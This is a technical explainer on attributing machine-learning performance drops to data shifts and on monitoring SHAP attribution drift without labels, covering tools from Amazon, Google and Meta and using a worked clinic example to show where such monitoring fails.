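Loss attributions divide an error among the model's features. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead divides a fall in performance among the changes in the data that caused it, using the Shapley formula with distributions as the players. The value of a set of distributions is the change in performance if only those distributions had changed from the original data.

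Suppose the clinic has its flu season and its new treatment at the same time. The two players are the mix of patients, P(x), and the relation between symptoms and outcome, P(y | x):

| What changes | Patients with both symptoms | Their true outcome | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 80 | 0 |
| Mix of patients only | 60% | 80 | 0 |
| Effect of treatment only | 40% | 40 | 640 |
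| Both | 60% | 40 | 960 |

The treatment gets ½(640 − 0) + ½(960 − 0) = 800 and the flu season gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(960 − 640) = 160. The flu season adds no error alone, but it puts more patients in the group that the model now scores wrongly. The clinic can see from this result, unlike from a loss attribution, that the main problem is a changed outcome and not a faulty column.

The clinic never observes the two middle rows, so the method estimates them by weighting the original data. To imitate the flu season, it counts each original patient with both symptoms 60/40 = 1.5 times and each patient with neither 20/40 = 0.5 times. With many features, Zhang and colleagues estimate these weights by training a classifier to tell the old data from the new. The weights fail if the new data contain cases that never occurred in the old data. The researchers also observed some random variation in the weights.

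The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, because performance figures alone can't identify the right cause. If an infection becomes more common and causes more fevers and coughs, an analyst can use a graph that includes the infection to trace the whole change to its frequency. Without the graph, the analyst might list fever and cough as separate changes. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single feature and an outcome, in which the model's error rises by the same amount whether the feature causes the outcome or the outcome causes the feature. The correct explanation differs between the two cases, and observational data often can't show which one applies.

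They tested the method on an XGBoost model that predicts deaths in intensive care, training it on four hospitals in the Midwestern US and applying it to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. To create a known change, they first removed some of the older patients from the training data. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method assigned 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to the change in age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on the two regions combined or on the 250 Southern patients alone. The explanation led to a useful repair, but the researchers had created part of the age difference, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

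They also tested a shortcut based on SHAP. It finds the features whose distributions have changed significantly, averages their absolute SHAP values on the new data, and scales the results so that they add up to the fall in performance. The shortcut gave incorrect attributions on datasets where the researchers knew the true cause. It can't assign any of the fall to a change in the outcome, or to a variable that the model doesn't use.

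Later methods divide the fall in performance in stages. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) first separates the effect of a changed mix of cases from that of a changed relation between features and outcome, then divides each part among the variables. A hospital readmission model did worse on heart-failure patients than on general patients mainly because the mix of cases differed, and two diagnoses accounted for most of the variable-level effect. An insurance coverage model did worse in Louisiana than in Nebraska mainly because the relation between features and outcome differed, and income contributed most to that difference.

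An average can also hide who is affected. In the clinic, the treatment raises the mean squared error by 640 overall, but by 1,600 for patients with both symptoms and not at all for everyone else. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), looks for subgroups where the model's performance fell by a large amount. It then tests whether a change in only a few variables would explain the fall in all these subgroups. If the test can't reject an explanation, SHIFT flags those variables as potentially important. With little data, a test rejects few explanations, so a long list of flagged variables may only mean that the sample is too small.

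*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) proposes checking such attributions by restoring the features with the largest shares to their earlier distribution and seeing whether performance recovers by a matching amount. A related check removes those features, retrains the model and measures whether the change in the data still reduces performance as much. The clinic can run a similar check on the patient whose fever is missing from the record. Correcting the fever entry reduces the error from 6,400 to 0, while changing the cough entry leaves it at 6,400.

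## Monitoring without outcomes by comparing attributions over time

Loss attributions need the true outcome, which often arrives too late. According to Google Cloud, the delay is days, weeks or months in fraud detection, lending and online advertising. Google's engineers monitor the feature attributions and the distribution of the features instead. Ordinary SHAP values need only the row and the model, so a system can compute them as soon as the model makes a prediction. It can then compare recent values with those from a baseline, such as the training data.

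### Attribution drift as filtered input drift

When the model and the reference data are fixed, TreeSHAP always gives the same row the same attributions. The distribution of attributions can therefore change only if the distribution of rows changes.

Attribution drift also can't be larger than the input drift behind it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Any event about attributions, such as "fever's attribution is above 20", is also an event about rows, because it picks out the rows with such an attribution. The largest difference for attributions is therefore at most the largest difference for rows. By the same reasoning, scores can't drift more than attributions, because a score is the sum of its attributions plus a constant. If *d* is the total variation distance between the old and new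 distributions, then

$$d(\text{scores}) \le d(\text{attributions}) \le d(\text{rows})$$

The same holds for the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, but not for measures that depend on units, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Attributions have the units of the model's output, so their Wasserstein distance can be larger or smaller than that of the features.

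Suppose the clinic also records each patient's home district, which the model doesn't use and which is unrelated to the symptoms. The table gives the total variation distance for four changes, using interventional attributions with the 100 training patients as reference data.

| Change | Rows | Attributions | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu season | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ten cough-only patients replace the ten fever-only patients | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
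| Fever and cough become unrelated (25 patients in each group) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Share of patients from one district rises from 50% to 90% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the main benefit of monitoring attributions, which is that a column the model doesn't use cannot cause an alarm. The second row shows why attributions can be more useful than scores. Patients with one symptom score 0 whichever symptom they have, but their attributions differ. A change in the outcomes alone, such as the new treatment, leaves all three distances at 0.

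These results hold only if the reference data and the model stay fixed and the attribution method gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. Interventional and path-dependent TreeSHAP both meet this last condition. Retraining the model can change the attributions even for the same patients.

### Why attributions can be easier to test

A table with a hundred columns has too many combinations of values to compare directly, so most monitoring systems test one column at a time. These tests miss changes in how the columns relate to each other. When fever and cough become unrelated in the clinic, half of the patients still have a fever and half still have a cough, so testing each column separately does not detect the change.

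Fever's attribution does change. It has four possible values, one for each combination of symptoms, because the model's use of fever depends on cough:

| Fever's attribution | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 10% | 25% |
| −16 | 40% | 25% |
| −36 | 10% | 25% |

A single column of attributions now contains the whole change in the relation between the symptoms. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares attributions with complete rows, not single columns. A test of the rows could have found the same change by counting the four combinations of symptoms.

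This advantage exists only where the model has interactions between features. If the model added 40 points for a fever and 40 for a cough, fever's interventional attribution would depend only on whether the patient had a fever, so its distribution would stay the same unless the fever rate changed.

Input tests can also cover several columns together. *FMMO* (2026) combines TreeSHAP with a drift detector from NannyML, a model-monitoring library, to monitor tree models. The detector compresses the rows with principal component analysis and reconstructs them, so it can detect structural changes that single-column tests miss.

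### Comparing rankings

The simplest way to monitor attributions is to compare the order of the features. Amazon added this to SageMaker Model Monitor, its service for monitoring deployed models, in December 2020. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, explain that they wanted a measure that responds more strongly when a feature with a high attribution in training falls in the ranking. They chose normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score for comparing rankings:

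$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *m* is the number of features, *fᵢ* is the feature in position *i* in training, *f′ᵢ* is the feature in position *i* in the live data, and *a* is a feature's importance in training. The logarithm gives less weight to lower positions. The score is 1 if the order hasn't changed, and the service raises an alert when it falls below 0.90.

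AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates the formula with a hypothetical college admissions model. In training, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, so the order is reversed. The numerator is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715, and the denominator is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The score is 0.69, which raises an alert.

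The same formula gives these scores for other live rankings:

| Live ranking | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, GPA, class rank (every attribution a tenth of its training value) | 1.00 | No |
| SAT, class rank, GPA | 0.94 | No |
| GPA, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| GPA, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | Yes |
| Class rank, SAT, GPA | 0.71 | Yes |
| Class rank, GPA, SAT | 0.69 | Yes |

The SAT score can drop from first place in the live ranking without triggering an alert. The monitoring score depends on the live attributions only through their order, because *a* comes from training. If a fault made the model give nearly the same prediction to everyone, all attributions would shrink, but the monitoring score could stay at 1.

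With two features, even reversing their ranking raises an alert only if one was at least 1.6 times as important as the other in training. In the clinic example, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives fever an importance of 26 and cough 16.4, a ratio of 1.59. Swapping them gives a score of 0.903, just above the threshold, so there is no alert.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, found similar problems in experiments. They trained an XGBoost model on two features with a mean of 1, then raised both means to 2. The distributions of the attributions changed, but the ranking of the features did not. In tests on US census data, they gradually added people from a group absent from training. NDCG stopped responding once the new group made up between 20% and 40% of the data.

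They also give a linear example, which shows why the reference data must stay fixed. Both features' averages rise by the same amount, and each feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the average. With the old average, every attribution shifts upwards. But Mougan and colleagues subtract the new average from the new data, which cancels the shift and makes the old and new attribution distributions identical.

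Nigenda and colleagues write that attribution drift can give an early signal of falling accuracy without waiting for outcomes, but they don't test this. Their experiments cover when to retrain a model, how much computation it takes to collect data, and how reliably the service detects changes in fairness measures. They cite a Google blog post for the link between attributions and accuracy. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) reviews later work on tabular data and reports that none of it examines whether the alarm comes before the model fails, or by how much.

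Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. It did the same with SageMaker Clarify, the service that computes the attributions, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can still use both, but Amazon plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source tools instead and lists attribution drift among the functions they support, but it gives instructions only for input drift, model accuracy and bias. One of the recommended systems raises an alert when more than 30% of the features have drifted, whether or not the model relies on them.

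### Distance thresholds for each feature

Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, monitors each feature separately. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, it measures the distance between the live distribution and a baseline, which can be the training data or an earlier period of live data. It raises an alert when a feature passes its threshold, which is 0.3 by default.

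Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists two distances for comparing distributions of features or predictions. L-infinity distance, used for categorical data, is the largest change in any one category's share. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also works for numerical data, compares each distribution with the average of the two. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

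A threshold of 0.3 can miss changes that matter. In the clinic's flu season, the share of patients with a fever rises from 50% to 70%, an L-infinity distance of 0.2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new distributions of fever's attribution is only 0.04. Neither would trigger an alert at the default threshold, although the average score rises from 32 to 48. The team therefore has to set its own thresholds, for example by measuring how much the distances vary between ordinary weeks.

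Measuring a separate distance for each feature can detect changes that a ranking misses. If every attribution shrinks tenfold, the ranking stays the same, but each distribution becomes much narrower. Attributions are numbers for every type of feature, so the same test works for ages, postcodes and blood groups. Google Cloud points out that a feature's attributions can change because its interactions changed, even if its own distribution did not, as happened with fever in the clinic.

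Because attributions can be added together, a team can also monitor groups of related features. Google Cloud gives the example of a lending model in which a loan's grade, sub-grade and purpose together describe the type of loan. Adding their attributions gives one number per applicant to monitor, but it hides changes that cancel out within the group.

Google Cloud also says that large drift in the attributions of the most important features usually means large drift in the predictions. This is often true, but changes in different features can cancel out. When cough-only patients replace fever-only patients in the clinic, both attributions change but the scores stay the same.

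The attribution monitoring requires Vertex Explainable AI, which computes the attributions. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026, will shut it down on 16 March 2027, and suggests the open-source libraries SHAP and LIME as alternatives. Unless Google provides another source of attributions, the monitoring will presumably stop working then. Teams that run TreeSHAP themselves can use the same distances to compare its attributions over time.

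### Training a classifier to separate old attributions from new

Mougan and colleagues compare all the attributions together. Their method, the Explanation Shift Detector, trains a second model to distinguish old attributions from new ones:

1. Train the prediction model on the training data.
2. Compute attributions for held-out rows from the same period as the training data. Using rows that the model did not train on reduces the effect of overfitting.
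3. Compute attributions for the new rows with the same model.
4. Label the old attributions 0 and the new ones 1, and train a classifier on part of them to predict the label.
5. Measure the classifier's AUC on the rest.

The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new row a higher score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance, so it has found no drift. In the clinic's flu season, the best possible classifier ranks patients with both symptoms as most likely to be new and patients with neither as least likely, and its AUC is 0.62.

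If the classifier is a logistic regression, its weights indicate which features' attributions have changed. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on 2014 census data from California, then applied it to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The detector's AUC was lowest for California, where only the year differed, and highest for Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most. For a model that predicts long commutes, Kansas differed most. The same population change can therefore affect one model more than another, which a test of the inputs alone can't detect.

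The detector's result also depends on the complexity of the model it monitors. When a new population group arrived, decision trees with one or two levels of splits were unaffected, while deeper trees showed clear attribution drift. In another test with a new group, Mougan and colleagues tried 42 combinations of prediction model and detector. The AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625, so the choice of prediction model or detector could determine whether a team noticed the drift.

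Mougan and colleagues also tested whether the choice between interventional and conditional attributions matters. On four census tasks, the detector's AUC was almost identical with both, for example 0.736438 and 0.736439 for income. But both the prediction model and the detector were linear. A linear model's attributions of either kind are weighted sums of the same inputs, so a linear detector can usually detect a shift equally well with either. The result doesn't show that the choice is unimportant for trees with correlated features.

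### Testing the claim of greater sensitivity

The paper argues that attributions are a more sensitive indicator than inputs or predictions. The main evidence is a simulation in which a boosted-tree model learns an outcome equal to *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃. All three features have a mean of 0. The researchers then gradually raise the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₂ without changing the distribution of either one. They measure how closely each method's drift score follows the true correlation:

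| Method | Correlation with the true shift |
|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 |
| NDCG of the feature ranking | 0.52 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks one column at a time, measuring the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it can't detect a change that leaves each column's distribution the same.

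By the inequality, the best classifier on inputs is at least as good as the best one on attributions. But the classifier on inputs scored low because Mougan and colleagues used a logistic regression as the detector, which cannot detect a change in correlation from the raw features. It weights each feature according to how its average differs between the old and new data, and here all the averages stay at 0.

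Attributions put this change into a form that a logistic regression can use. If the model has learned the formula exactly and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are uncorrelated in the reference rows, the attributions of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both *x*₁*x*₂/2. When the correlation rises from 0 to ρ, so does the average of *x*₁*x*₂, and the average of each attribution therefore rises from 0 to ρ/2. Adding an *x*₁*x*₂ column to the inputs would give the logistic regression the same information.

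The clinic example gives a similar result when fever and cough become unrelated:

| Inputs to the logistic regression | AUC |
|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 0.500 |
| The score alone | 0.575 |
| The two attributions | 0.575 |
| Fever, cough and a column for having both | 0.650 |

The attributions outperform the raw columns but not the score. The added column gives the best result because it lets the classifier distinguish patients with one symptom from those with none or both. Mougan and colleagues' summary of methods also lists a classifier on inputs as able to detect a change in how features relate. Their simulation therefore shows that attributions make a simple detector more effective, but it doesn't show that they contain information the inputs lack.

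Monitoring the predictions also worked almost as well as monitoring the attributions in the simulation, with 0.97 against 0.99. The average prediction rises by ρ too, but *x*₃ adds unrelated variation, which makes the change harder to detect. Monitoring the attributions avoids this problem because *x*₃ has its own column.

A high correlation with the true shift means that a method's score rises with the shift, but not that the method would raise an alarm in time. A score that rose linearly with the shift, but only from 0.500 to 0.501, would have a perfect correlation. The correlation also doesn't measure how often a method raises false alarms.

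Another simulation tests each column separately for a change between two periods, with 50,000 rows from each. The correlation between two features rises from 0 to 0.2. Tests on the features give p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on their attributions give p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Comparing the correlations directly would also have detected the change easily, because a sample of that size estimates a correlation with a standard error of about 0.0045.

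The paper's mathematical argument about correlation has a further problem. It uses a linear model of two features that are uncorrelated in training and have correlation ρ in the new data. Suppose both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a weight of 1 in the model. The conditional attribution of *x*₁ is *x*₁ in the old data. If we recompute the conditional expectations on the new data, it becomes

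$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$$

With ρ = 0.2, a row with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 gets an attribution of 1 for *x*₁ before the change and 1.1 after it, although neither the row nor the model has changed. The difference comes from the new correlation, which the method includes in the attributions. With interventional attributions and fixed reference data, the attribution is *x*₁ in both periods, so a test of that column detects no change.

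On real data, the detector's advantage over input tests disappears. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on white respondents to the US census and gradually added Black respondents to the new data. The model did not use race as a feature. With an XGBoost model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of Black respondents, and the detector had 0.98, a difference they describe as statistically insignificant. The Wasserstein distance between predictions also had a correlation of 0.98.

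The clearest advantage of attributions over inputs in these experiments is that irrelevant shifts don't affect them. When a third simulation shifted a feature that had no effect on the outcome, the input test detected drift, but the attributions and predictions did not change. Attributions can also identify which features are responsible for drift, which a single distance between predictions can't do.

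### Finding the cause of an anomaly at Meta

Meta uses attributions mainly to diagnose problems it already knows about. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for advertising models that predict whether people will engage with an item. These models retrain continuously on new data and can each use thousands of features. Engineers detect a problem by comparing the predicted number of engagements with the actual number, which is available soon afterwards. They then need to find which features caused it.

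The system uses feature ablation instead of SHAP. It replaces one feature at a time with a fixed default value and measures the change in the prediction. A feature's importance is the median absolute change among the rows where replacing it changed the prediction, multiplied by the share of such rows. The system calculates this importance on data from before and during the anomaly, using the same saved version of the model. An expert then investigates the 30 features whose importance changed most.

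Two of the design choices would also help a system that uses TreeSHAP. The default values never change, for the same reason that reference data should stay fixed. The engineers also found that comparing an anomaly with the same hour on the previous day was less noisy than comparing it with the previous hour, because many features follow a daily cycle.

Vishnampet and colleagues tested the system on 11 cases of corrupted data. In ten, they introduced the fault themselves, for example by cubing a feature's values or deleting them. The last was based on a real fault and corrupted the encoding of two features, making their decoded vectors about 30,000 times too large. The system placed 15 of the 22 corrupted features (68%) in its top 30 and found at least one in every case. Ranking features by the change in their correlation with the predictions found 35% of the corrupted features and succeeded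 in half of the cases it could handle. In partly deleted data, ablation tended to miss features that had mattered little before, since losing them would change the predictions only slightly.

The engineers also tried running the system continuously to raise alarms. The alarms had low precision for corrupted features, because the engineers could not easily distinguish a fault from ordinary changes in the features, the outcomes and the relation between them. They still run the calculations continuously because this saves time once another signal has confirmed a problem.

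A general-purpose method needs some 20 million runs of the model to compare attributions between two sets of 10,000 rows with about 1,000 features. TreeSHAP avoids these runs for tree ensembles because it computes the attributions for all features together.

### Dividing a change in the average prediction

Attribution drift shows which features' contributions have changed, but not which kinds of patients became more or less common. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses such shifts in the patient mix to explain a change in the average prediction. Each split in a tree has a probability of sending a row left or right. The method applies the Shapley formula with the splits as the players, dividing the change in the average prediction among the changes in these probabilities.

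In the clinic's flu season, the average score rises from 32 to 48. The share of patients with a fever rises from 50% to 70%, and the share of those patients who also cough rises from 80% to 85.7%. ShapShift calculates the average score with each change alone and with both:

| What changes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0 |
| Share of patients with a fever | 44.8 |
| Share of fever patients with a cough | 34.3 |
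| Both | 48.0 |

The higher share of fevers accounts for ½(44.8 − 32) + ½(48 − 34.3) = 13.3 points, and the higher share of coughs among fever patients accounts for the other 2.7. The clinic can check these changes in the shares by counting patients. The average SHAP value of each symptom rises from 0 to 8, which divides the change equally between the symptoms but doesn't describe how the patients have changed.

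The explanation depends on the tree's structure, as path-dependent attributions do. If the tree splits on cough first, the same method attributes 13.3 points to the higher share of coughs and 2.7 points to the higher share of fevers among patients who cough.

No single tree in an ensemble determines the average prediction, so ShapShift analyses each tree in turn and adds a term for the part of the change that the tree's splits don't explain. It then presents the tree with the smallest unexplained part. In a breast cancer example with 100 trees, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% for the best tree to 31.2% for the worst.

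Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 changes in US census data, each between two random combinations of state and year. For ensembles of 100 trees with eight leaves each, the unexplained part averaged less than 6%. They also checked the explanations by reweighting the old data to match one new probability at a time. The median correlation between the size of each attribution and the resulting effect on the average prediction was above 0.998.

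Even when little of the change is left unexplained, another tree might explain it almost as well with different splits. The computation needed for exact values also grows exponentially with the number of splits in a tree. For large trees, Bewley and colleagues either estimate the values by sampling or cut the tree back to its most informative splits. A 15-leaf version of a 1,000-leaf tree took 1.12 seconds and left 6.8% of the change unexplained.

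## Failures that attribution monitoring misses

Attribution monitoring detects nothing when only the outcomes change, as with the clinic's new treatment. It can also miss changes that do alter the attributions, because many systems compare only the attributions' ranking or average.

### Concept drift without input drift

Mougan and colleagues state that their own detector can miss a change in the relation between features and outcome. In a version of their example with simple numbers, the outcome is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, and a linear model has learned this exactly. The two features are independent and have the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The relation then changes to *x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The inputs, predictions and attributions keep their distributions, and so do the outcomes, because the features have swapped roles. The model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 2, the average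 of (*x*₁ − *x*₂)².

A similar test with XGBoost changed the outcome from *x*₁²*x*₂ to *x*₁*x*₂². The attributions differed only after a second model was trained on the new outcomes. A team that has the new outcomes can also measure the model's error directly and use loss attributions to divide it among the features.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tests this limit on 1.37 million LendingClub loans. A logistic regression trained on loans from 2008 scored loans from the next ten years, while four monitors tracked the features, the scores, and the uncertainty and confidence of the predictions. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcome, repaid or defaulted, for 3% of the 2009 loans, rising to 25% of the loans from 2013 onward. None of the monitors' readings could change, because the monitors use only the features and the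 model's predictions. Attributions depend on the same information, so monitoring them would also have missed the flipped outcomes.

Another of Solozobov's tests is more useful in practice, because real drift often changes inputs and outcomes together. It added noise to three features, once with the outcomes unchanged and once with up to 20% of them flipped. The monitors reacted to the noise, but their readings were identical in both cases, so the size of an alarm gives no information about how many outcomes have changed. One monitor used the population stability index, which sums (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the bins of a distribution. For the 2013 scores, the noise raised the index from 1.03 to 1.21 whether or not the outcomes had changed.

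In fraud detection, criminals may change their methods without changing how their transactions look. A companion study, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), simulated this by relabelling fraudulent transactions as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%. The study's monitors raised no alarm in any of five periods.

Solozobov suggests monitoring disagreement between several models as a possible remedy. But if the models are fixed, their disagreement on a row also depends only on that row. Disagreement can reveal a change in outcomes only if at least one model is retrained on recent outcomes.

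In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 172 pairs of data distributions from eight tabular datasets and found that the most common kind of shift was a change in the relation between features and outcome. Few real shifts leave the inputs exactly unchanged, so monitoring may still raise an alarm, but the alarm responds only to the change in the inputs.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, studied such a failure in a LightGBM model that ranks up to 100 AI-linked US stocks by expected return. The 90-day average correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell to about −0.07 in 2021 and to about zero in 2024, when investors' preferences changed. A second model estimated how unreliable each stock's prediction was. Its estimates worked for individual stocks, but when combined into one daily warning they barely distinguished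 good trading days from bad ones (AUC about 0.55). An index based on the ranker's recent success, which requires actual returns, had an AUC of 0.72.

Sanderink proves that no combination of such estimates can beat chance if the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same. In one test, combining the estimates for 10,000 images detected blurring and other corruptions with an AUC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.5. The stock ranker also had a small sample of closely related stocks, so the theorem doesn't account for all of its weak result.

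Incomplete outcomes can still be useful. Monitoring the ranker's success on partial returns, before the 20-day forecast period had ended, gave a warning a median of 25 trading days earlier than monitoring a slower average of its past success.

### Why accuracy needs outcomes or assumptions

The limit applies to any estimate of accuracy from unlabelled data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider a team that knows exactly the old distribution of rows and outcomes and the new distribution of rows. They prove that the team can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if its assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between features and outcomes. If two relations were possible, they would differ on some rows, so a classifier could be more accurate under one than the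 other.

It follows that no method can work for every type of shift. Suppose the clinic predicts flu for every patient with a fever. Of its 100 patients, 45 have flu and a fever, 5 have flu without a fever, 15 have a fever without flu, and 35 have neither. The prediction is wrong for 20 of them. Later, 78 of every 100 patients have a fever, up from 60. Two explanations fit this change:

| What happened | What stayed the same | Flu cases per 100 patients | Wrong predictions per 100 |
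|---|---|---|---|
| More people with fevers come to the clinic | 75% of patients with a fever have flu, and 12.5% of the others | 61.3 | 22.3 |
| Flu has spread | 90% of flu patients have a fever, and 30% of the others | 80 | 14 |

Statisticians call the change in the first row covariate shift and the one in the second row label shift. The fever records are the same in both cases, so the clinic can't tell from them whether the prediction has become more or less accurate. Garg and colleagues prove the same point with a mixture of two normal distributions.

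Under either assumption, the clinic can estimate the error by reweighting its old labelled patients. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), performance estimation methods commonly assume covariate shift. The new treatment breaks this assumption for the risk model. The mix of patients is unchanged, so every old patient gets a weight of 1 and the estimated error is 0, but the true error is 640. If the flu season coincides with the new treatment, the weights change but the estimate is still 0, while the true error is 960.

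Other methods depend on assumptions too:

- Garg and colleagues' own method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of old rows below it equals the old error rate. The share of new rows below the same threshold is the estimated new error. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The estimate uses only the model's confidence, so a change in the outcomes alone doesn't affect it.
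- PAPE, the method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2024), corrects the model's probabilities for the new mix of rows. It gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives across more than 900 combinations of datasets and models from US census data. The documentation of NannyML's *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE)* lists the conditions: no concept drift, enough data, and no new rows outside the range of the old ones.
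- The method in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcomes and the features to shift together, but only if few features shift.
- *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* estimates the missing outcomes by matching the new rows to old ones, then uses Shapley values to divide the expected effect on performance among the features. A variant needs no estimated outcomes, but it explains changes in the model's confidence, not in its accuracy.
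- D3M, the algorithm in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), uses disagreement between predictions to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Its guarantees also hold only under stated assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

Unlabelled data alone can't confirm that the relation between features and outcome hasn't changed, which is the most important assumption. A team has to justify this assumption from knowledge of how the data arise, or check it against some outcomes. Solozobov recommends regular audits of a labelled sample.

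### What global importance hides

Suppose a software update swaps "yes" and "no" in the clinic's cough column. The 40 patients with both symptoms now appear to have only a fever, and the 40 with neither appear to have only a cough. The model is unchanged, and the attributions are interventional, with the original 100 patients as reference data.

| Recorded symptoms | Patients before | Patients after | Score | Fever's SHAP value | Cough's SHAP value |
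|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 40 | 10 | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Fever only | 10 | 40 | 0 | 4 | −36 |
| Cough only | 10 | 40 | 0 | −36 | 4 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 | 0 | −16 | −16 |

The fault raises the mean squared error from 0 to 3,200, because the 40 high-risk patients now score 0 and ten low-risk patients score 80. Fever's global importance is still (10 × 24 + 40 × 4 + 40 × 36 + 10 × 16)/100 = 20, and cough's is also still 20. Fever's absolute attributions average 20 both among patients with one recorded symptom (4 and 36) and among the others (24 and 16), so moving patients between the two groups does not change its importance.

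| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global importance of each symptom | 20 | 20 |
| Patients with a recorded fever | 50% | 50% |
| Patients with a recorded cough | 50% | 50% |
| Average SHAP value of each symptom, with its sign | 0 | −12 |
| Patients scored 80 | 40% | 10% |
| Average score | 32 | 8 |

Comparing the rankings by NDCG gives a perfect score of 1, and testing each input column separately detects no change. The change shows up immediately in the share of patients scored 80, and also in the attributions if the clinic keeps their signs or compares their whole distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between fever's old and new attributions is 0.28, which is seven times as large as in the flu season but just below Google's default threshold of 0.3.

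A classifier trained to separate the old attributions from the new ones could reach an AUC of 0.80. A logistic regression could reach only 0.65, no better than using the score alone, because no straight line can separate the point for patients with neither symptom, (−16, −16), from the two points for patients with one symptom. The first point lies exactly midway between the other two.

None of these comparisons estimates the harm. If the clinic assumes covariate shift and reweights its old patients to match the new records, the estimated error is 0, because the old patients whose records said "fever only" did have a low risk. A real change in the patient mix could also produce the same records, and the model would then be as accurate as before.

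Other summaries can also hide large changes. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) studies a method that scores how well each new observation fits the earlier data and tests whether the scores still look ordinary. With two normally distributed variables, the averages can move any distance along a certain line without changing the distribution of the scores. In simulations, the method failed to detect a very large shift along this line. As with global importance, the change is hidden because different datasets can produce the same summary.

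### Tests with added noise

*FMMO*, by Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, tested whether TreeSHAP feature rankings change when a model's performance drops. They trained random forests (which average many independently grown trees) and XGBoost models on 70% of each of several datasets, then added noise to the features of the remaining 30%. The noise was either Gaussian or a stronger "uniform" type that multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it. They ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value before and after adding the noise, and compared the top three, five and ten.

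| Data and noise | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Top five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gaussian | Random forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | Same, in the same order |
| Synthetic, Gaussian | XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.840 | One replaced |
| Household spending, uniform | XGBoost | 0.854 | 0.795 | Same, in the same order |
| Local crime rates, uniform | XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.814 | One replaced, most of the order changed |

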